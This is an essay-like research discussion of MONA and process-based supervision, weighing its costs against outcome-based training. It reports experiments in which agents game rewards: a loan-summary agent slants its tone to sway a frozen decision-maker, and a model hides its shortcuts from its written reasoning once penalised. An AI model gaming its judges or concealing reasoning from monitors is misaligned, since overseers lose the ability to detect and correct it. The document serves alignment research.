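The last remaining way results can return to the training is through the judge's approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct this approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect that the more approval depends on what the agent achieves, the more reward the agent will get and the less safe it will be. The table applies each construction to the isosceles-triangle example, where the agent's program scores 0.6 after thorough tests and 1.0 after easy ones.

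| How the judge arrives at approval | When easy tests win more approval than thorough ones |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself, and whether the step would help her | If she would wrongly expect easy tests to help her write a correct program |
| Predicts how useful the step is, assuming that the agent will carry on | If she doesn't see why coverage matters |
| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | If the predictor forecasts the score without explaining it |
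| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses her score | If her program contains a mistake that only thorough tests catch |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and uses its score | Always, by 1.0 to 0.6 |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality, and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Always, by 1.0 to 0.6 |

When the judge makes the prediction herself, the agent is rewarded only for steps whose value she can see. If she asks a more powerful predictor, she can approve a wider range of plans, but she must then trust that the forecast reflects real progress and not a trick.

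When someone finishes the task and the judge uses the score, results affect the training again, which makes some gaming worthwhile for the agent. If the judge finishes the task herself, the agent can't gain from gaming that she would never carry out, such as submitting a program that always answers "yes". But it can gain from gaming that she completes by accident. Suppose she writes an honest program with one mistake, which scores 90% on the thorough tests and 100% on the easy ones. Training then favours the easy tests. More generally, the agent gains by taking the first step of a trick and nudging her towards the rest.

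If the agent finishes the task, even this protection disappears. Farquhar and colleagues say that a developer who has the agent finish the task in a simulator could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning there. Replaying the whole task in reality makes MONA equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The order of the list is mostly conjecture. In the follow-up with the camera puzzle, Heath tested approval that was exact, noisy, deliberately wrong or learned, but left approval from simulated outcomes for future work. Farquhar and colleagues did run one experiment on approval that comes from someone else finishing the task.

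### The frozen decision-maker

The experiment used the loan task, in which the recorded answer is "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. The agent had learned to decide without using nationality when it had a one-step horizon and a language model rated each summary for mentions of nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step horizon but changed the source of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that doesn't change during training, and had it accept or reject the application. The summary's approval was the reward this decision earned when checked against the recorded answer. The idea resembles an earlier proposal called decoupled approval. It seems sensible, because the summary gets credit for being useful to a decision-maker while the agent gets none for anything it does later.

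Gaming quickly reappeared. The agent learned to write more favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and less favourable ones for English applicants, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone of the summaries. When the researchers repeated their earlier check of changing only the nationality on the applications, the reward fell, which showed that the decisions depended on nationality.

In ordinary training, the agent that writes the summary and the agent that reads it are the same network, so they can develop a private code. Freezing the decision-maker prevents this, because a frozen model can't learn a new code. But the agent could still sway the frozen model through tone, since the model already responded to tone as many readers would. The agent only had to find the right wording by trial and error, which is easy when the reader never changes.

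A simplified calculation shows how strong the incentive was. Suppose the tone of the summary determines the frozen model's decision in a fraction $t$ of cases, and cash flow determines it in the rest. The decision matches the recorded answer every time in the first group and 70% of the time in the second, so the average approval is

$$t\times 1+(1-t)\times 0.4=0.4+0.6\,t$$

A neutral summary earns an approval score of 0.4. If the summary's tone sways half the decisions, the score rises to 0.7. The more the agent influences the reader, the higher its score, so training keeps pushing it toward more influence.

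The short credit horizon can't prevent this, because the simulation adds the reward for the later decision to the score for the current step, so a trick that once needed two steps now needs only one.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the judge, not on its real consequences. The experiment supports this for tasks where the final measure is flawed, but not where the measure is sound, as in the shopping experiment.

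### How much gaming comes back

In the experiments, returning results to the training didn't always bring back gaming. In the loan task, the honest MONA agent also received a reward for matching the recorded answer, but only for the step in which it made the decision. By then it could no longer see the applicant's nationality, so it couldn't use that reward to game the measure. Even ordinary training sometimes produced honest agents, as in early versions of the coding task.

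In the camera puzzle, gaming grew with the credit horizon, and more complicated tricks appeared only at longer horizons. This shows more directly that gaming can be a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the result also applies to step size, so the more complicated the gaming is, the larger the steps can safely be.

But reducing the weight on results isn't the same as shortening the horizon. Suppose a developer bases a share $w$ of each loan summary's approval on the frozen model's decision, and the rest on a rater who doesn't react to tone. A slanted summary then gains $0.6\,w\,t$ over a neutral one. With $w$ at 0.1 and $t$ at 0.5, the gain is 0.03. This is small and training may take longer to find it, but nothing pushes the other way. If the rater also deducts $d$ from the total for a slanted tone, slanting pays only when

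$$0.6\,w\,t>d$$

and a small enough $w$ does remove the incentive. Somebody has to notice the slant to make that deduction, however, and the purpose of MONA was to avoid depending on that.

Ought thought the world would probably be in good shape if most advanced systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation, but it didn't say how small. The loan experiments suggest that a developer can't settle that just by looking at what fraction of the reward comes from results. It also matters which steps can influence those results, and whether the judge would object to the ways they could do so.

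## How large the cost is, and when it is worth paying

The more competence developers lose by leaving results out of training, the more tempted they will be to include them. Estimates of this loss differ enormously. Byrnes thinks it could be unbounded for very capable agents, while OpenAI reported in 2023 that supervising steps had improved a system. Both could be right, because their claims concern different tasks and different kinds of process supervision.

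The size of the loss also depends on how developers measure it. Suppose a developer trains one agent on outcomes, $o$, and another on process, $p$. Let $M$ be an agent's measured score, $W$ the real usefulness of its work on the same scale, and $G=M-W$ the amount by which the score overstates that usefulness. Then

$$M(o)-M(p)=\big(W(o)-W(p)\big)+\big(G(o)-G(p)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the cost the developer sees. The first bracket on the right is the true competence cost, and the second is the extra score the outcome-trained agent gets from gaming.

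In the isosceles-triangle example, the program that always answers "yes" scores 1.0 after easy tests, and the honest program scores 0.6 after thorough ones, so the apparent cost of honest training is 0.4. If the first program is worth 0 and the honest one is worth 0.6, the true cost is −0.6, because the developer gets a better program. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", so a developer who looks only at the score will nearly always see a cost, whether or not there is one.

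### Step scores in mathematics

Researchers have measured the effect of step scores mostly in mathematics, where the final measure is accurate and gaming does little to inflate it. Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process-based and outcome-based training in 2022, using school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Their most outcome-based method trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, while their most process-based method trained it to imitate solutions written by people. Each trained model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a judge selected one.

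| Training | How one solution was selected | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Judge trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
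| Imitation of worked solutions | Judge trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, and it made correct answers much more likely to have sound reasoning behind them. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by two to get 12. That answer is correct, so the solution received full credit in training despite the false statement.

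The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the people who checked the solutions often disagreed. In the last row, the rate is 0.5% if both checkers must find a mistake and 6.5% if one is enough. The extra work in process supervision was in the labels. A final answer is one to four tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process), while a worked solution is hundreds of tokens long.

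Lightman and colleagues made a similar comparison at OpenAI in 2023, with harder competition problems and many more labels. A judge trained on step labels selected better solutions than one trained on final answers, and with its help the system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. The judge's advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of this work, called the result a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". The researchers hoped the result would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, but said nobody knew how far it would generalise.

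This was good evidence about judges that choose among finished solutions. But Lightman and colleagues didn't use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what happens when a model trains against such a judge for a long time.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried a process reward model in large-scale reinforcement learning while developing its R1 reasoning model, and dropped it for three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, models learn to game the reward model, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the procedure. DeepSeek still found the reward model useful for ranking finished solutions, but thought its benefits in training were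 too small to justify the extra computing.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with rule-based rewards and no human solutions to imitate. It solved 77.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME competition on a single attempt. The researchers think that imitating people can hold a model back, because written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them. R1-Zero learned to do both without demonstrations, which gives some support to the view that prescribing the process can exclude useful strategies. But DeepSeek gave no figures for its failed attempt with step scores, and stressed that the failure didn't mean the approach couldn't work.

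An experiment with agents supports DeepSeek's third reason. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when an agent was trained against a learned step judge, its success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the judge's scores kept rising. The judge had been trained on 10,000 attempts by an earlier version of the agent. The paper suggests that this was too few, or that the agent's behaviour had moved too far from those attempts. A developer who used only the judge's scores to decide when to stop training would have lost 12 percentage points of success.

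A more recent comparison favours step scores again, though only for a very small model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on school word problems. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a deduction for very long solutions. They mixed this with a reward for the right final answer in different proportions.

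| Share of the reward that came from steps | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| None | 53.8% |

With 1,319 test problems, the 10-point gap between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of problems. But the researchers trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The reward for steps also contained most of the information in the final answer, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces that answer.

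In the paper's detailed results, training only on steps produced less valid reasoning than training only on answers, contrary to the paper's summary. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained only on steps were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained only on answers and 60% for the one that got 90% of its reward from steps. A model rewarded for each matching calculation can score well without connecting those calculations properly.

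Step scores are most useful in mathematics when final answers give no guidance. The usual training method compares several attempts at a problem and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing from the reward if every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all eight attempts fail is about 66%. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and 82.9% of those in a harder one.

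Agrawal and colleagues' method trains on final answers when some attempts succeed and others fail, and uses a judge of individual steps only when all attempts fail. They report gains in average accuracy of about 20% for one model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. They limited the judge's role because its scores were a poor guide to correctness on harder problems, where it often gave correct solutions low marks. This makes it difficult to replace outcomes entirely, since hard problems are also where a model most needs the judge's help.

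### The cost that nobody has measured

None of these comparisons measures how much performance a model loses on a long task when each step is credited only with its own score. Palandye and colleagues averaged the step scores into a single reward for the whole solution, and Agrawal and colleagues credited each step with the scores of all later steps. Both methods could therefore still reward a poor step that led to higher scores later.

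The closest measurement comes from the variant in which Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode. Its error rate was 34.4% when it gave a single answer without a judge's help. The rate was 31.2% for a variant that chose whole solutions by the score of a judge trained on final answers, and 35.0% for a model trained directly on final answers. When a judge selected from 96 solutions, the first two models had almost equal error rates, 12.9% and 12.7%. The one-step horizon therefore raised the error rate by about three percentage points at most, and the different judges may account for some of that.

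This is weak evidence about agents. The solutions had at most 15 steps, and school mathematics rarely requires a step whose benefit appears only much later. Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because wrong reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant, by contrast, can manipulate users into reporting higher satisfaction.

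Small differences can also become large over many steps. Suppose a one-step agent makes a choice that ruins the task at 2% of its steps, and an outcome-trained agent avoids all of these mistakes. On a two-step task, the one-step agent succeeds 96% of the time, so an experiment might not detect the difference. On a fifty-step task, it succeeds only

$$0.98^{50}\approx 36\%$$

of the time. This is a pessimistic calculation, since agents can often go back and correct a mistake, but it shows why the two-step experiments with language models can't settle the question. Heath's grid study used longer tasks, but its agents with a learned judge had too little training for a fair comparison.

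Most work on step scores for agents can't show the cost of ignoring outcomes either, because the scores themselves depend on outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than that of a line of mathematics, so researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. The paper proposes checking steps with a program instead, for example by testing whether an output has the type that the component declared. This needs no step labels or forecast of the result, but it catches only violations of what somebody has declared. In the dose-calculating program, such a check would confirm that the weight was a number but would not detect that it was in pounds.

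To properly measure how much competence an agent loses when its training ignores outcomes, researchers would have to train the same agent both ways on tasks with dozens of steps, using a judge that doesn't see results. They would also need an independent test of the finished work to tell whether an agent scored lower because it was less competent or because it gamed the reward less. Farquhar and colleagues did this for their two-step coding task, and the independent test gave the opposite ranking to the measured reward.

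### Results that arrive late or never

Process-based supervision loses little by ignoring outcomes when there are none to use, as with thirty-year forecasts. Ought also gives planning for an institution and AI alignment research as examples.

Other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation, produce results quickly. Ought worried that AI trained on outcomes would become very good at these tasks but give little help with long-term decisions. Process supervision would increase competence if it made agents useful for tasks with slow results, where training on outcomes could offer little.

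A developer could instead train an agent on quick results and hope the skills carry over. For example, the agent could learn from thousands of forecasts about next month and then make forecasts about 2056. A developer who refused to train on results would give up whatever skill carried over. How much would carry over is uncertain, because assuming that little will change can work well for forecasting next month's prices but works badly for forecasting the next thirty years.

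Without results, it is also hard to tell whether the judge is any good, as it was for the research proposals in *TASTE*. An agent trained on such judgements might be the best available and still not be very competent.

Many tasks lie between these extremes because their results are only a poor guide. A reader can rate a finished novel, but it is hard to tell from one rating which of the writer's decisions worked. An agent might learn more if the reader judged which of two settings for the story is more promising. DeepSeek could not construct a dependable reward for writing, among other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the researchers relied on examples from people for such tasks and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred updates, because a model can learn to game a learned judge as training goes on.

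Uesato and colleagues suggest supervising outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and supervising the process otherwise. Computer chip layout suits outcome supervision because a program can calculate the chip's area and power consumption, while judging the steps would take expert knowledge. Completeness is the harder requirement to meet, since a measure of area and power would be reliable but incomplete if it left out whether the chip overheated.

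### Paying before the gaming is visible

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify giving up good strategies that nobody understood. They recommended more monitoring first. They expect this tradeoff to change when developers can no longer detect important kinds of gaming or correct what they detect. For example, an agent might be running in too many places to replace, or might actively prevent its developers from changing it. They think MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient.

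They allow for exceptions before that point. A developer may need MONA to protect a property if even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable and no monitor can be trusted to catch them all. The loan task is one such case, because a bank that must not discriminate by nationality gains little from a monitor that detects only explicit mentions of nationality.

In an online discussion of MONA, a critic doubted that developers would have good reason to accept its performance loss, even later. The critic guessed that AI systems able to speed up safety research about twentyfold typically wouldn't engage in hidden long-term gaming. The critic therefore thought developers should accept the same loss for other safeguards, such as using weaker models where possible, or AI control, which means precautions designed to work even if a model is trying to cause harm. The critic would change this advice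 if MONA barely reduced performance, or if there were decent evidence that it prevented hidden long-term gaming with catastrophic consequences.

The critic's argument is about the best use of a limited budget, so a developer could accept that MONA works and still reject it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing serious harm without safeguards. MONA reduces this to 1% but loses 10% of the agent's useful work, while better monitoring also reduces it to 1% but loses only 2% of the work. Monitoring is then clearly the better choice. But if the monitor can't detect the gaming, the chance of harm stays at 2%, and the smaller loss of work is no reason to prefer monitoring.

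One MONA author replied that gaming can be invisible even when its effects are measurable. For example, ordinary training might teach a coding agent to leave out code that checks for errors, because its programs then run faster. The developers would penalise this if they noticed it, but they don't. Errors appear later, when people use the software, and everyone blames the difficulty of anticipating everything. An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn the habit. When the developers compare the two agents, they find that the MONA agent's code causes bugs much less often, and conclude that it is better without ever identifying the gaming.

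Developers could realistically compare two methods by counting the bugs that result from each. Suppose one agent from each method makes 5,000 changes to a program, and the developers later trace bugs to 100 of the first agent's changes and 50 of the second's. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, so they would have good evidence that the second method was better, even if they couldn't explain why. But this comparison works only if the bad effects appear often enough to count and do limited damage each time. It would not reveal a strategy that stayed harmless until it caused a disaster.

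The example also explains why developers might not try MONA even when it would be worthwhile. Suppose changing the training method costs $500,000, and ten apparently unrelated bugs cost $100,000 each to patch. Each patch looks cheaper than changing the method, so the developers keep patching, although one change would prevent all ten bugs. The critic accepted that this was plausible, and that research on realistic tasks could persuade developers to change the method by showing large benefits without a large cost. The critic thought developers would be much more likely to be persuaded once long-term gaming began to cause failures in products.

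The author's main reason for starting earlier was that a first attempt at MONA would probably go badly. Developers have to learn how to provide good foresight approval, and if they begin only when they urgently need it, their agents will perform worse than the method allows. Ought had made the same point about process supervision in general, expecting people to prefer it for the most important uses once outcome-trained systems caused trouble, but only if someone had already made it good enough to be a realistic option.

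This is a strong argument for research but a weaker one for using the method in products. A laboratory can practise the method on a few agents and tasks without accepting lower performance everywhere. This would also provide the missing measurements of how much the method lowers performance.

The critic suggested that laboratories could publish more about how they train their models, so that outsiders could notice when failures seemed to come from long-term optimisation. MONA's author doubted that this would work, because useful disclosures would have to be so extensive that they would conflict with security and companies' commercial interests, unless only a very small group received them.

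### What gaming looked like in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues based their advice on the assumptions that developers can usually see gaming in current systems and can correct it before it does great harm. Reports from 2026 support the first assumption better than the second.

METR observed gaming in Claude Opus 4.6 so often that it is not hidden, which supports the critic's case for spending on detection. But its frequency also shows that a leading developer's usual training had not removed it. Rogero's finding that exploits now involve more steps is more favourable to MONA, because MONA does not prevent single-step gaming.

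In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning, and the model learned to take more of its shortcuts without mentioning them in that reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues had warned of a similar effect from training against a weak monitor. The result weakens the assumption that developers can safely correct whatever they can see, since one way of correcting gaming made it harder to see.

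The same episode also supports the critic, because Google found the problem by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning, and could avoid it by leaving the reasoning out of the score. It didn't need a one-step horizon. The run also didn't demonstrate multi-step gaming, since a single step is enough for a model to take a shortcut and not mention it.

The critic asked for evidence of long-term gaming that escaped ordinary monitoring and that MONA prevented, and neither case provides it. Laboratories' reports alone are unlikely to provide it, because they can describe only the gaming that somebody found. Researchers could look for it more directly by training agents with and without MONA and comparing how well their work holds up months later. Until someone does, the reports justify spending more on monitoring and on testing MONA, but they don't show that developers should already accept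 all of its drawbacks.

### A smaller model as the alternative

The loss of capability also looks different if a developer has already decided to limit the danger and is choosing how. In another online exchange, a supporter of process-based training argued for comparing capability at a given level of risk. Developers who cared only about avoiding risk could simply build weaker systems, so the purpose of a safer training method is to reduce how much capability they have to give up.

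The supporter preferred a smaller model trained on an overseer's evaluations of its actions to a larger one trained only to imitate people. In this view, both kinds of training carry roughly the same risk, but evaluations may produce a more useful system, since a model can learn to do things the overseer likes but couldn't have demonstrated. A developer can then get the same performance from a smaller network, which leaves less room for computation that nobody understands. A limit on model size would also be easier to enforce than a ban on reinforcement learning.

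Suppose an outcome-trained model does 100 units of useful work but is too dangerous to use. A large imitator does 60 units at an acceptable risk, and a smaller model trained on approval does 70 at the same risk. Process supervision then yields 30 fewer units than outcome training, but 10 more than the imitator, the only other system the developer would be willing to use.

The other participant in the exchange disagreed about which change was riskier, and thought that moving from imitation to seeking approval was more likely to cause problems than making an imitator larger, although neither was very likely to. This participant also pointed out that a proposal already affects the world when an overseer discusses it with many people and AI assistants. A proposed product might never reach the market and still influence everyone in the discussion, so the agent could learn to make proposals for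 their effect on that discussion.

The supporter would have changed their mind given evidence that process-based training made deception more likely in models of equal capability. No experiment described here has compared the two methods for deception at equal capability. The gains researchers measured in mathematics don't settle the question, because a model can get better at satisfying its judge without becoming safer.
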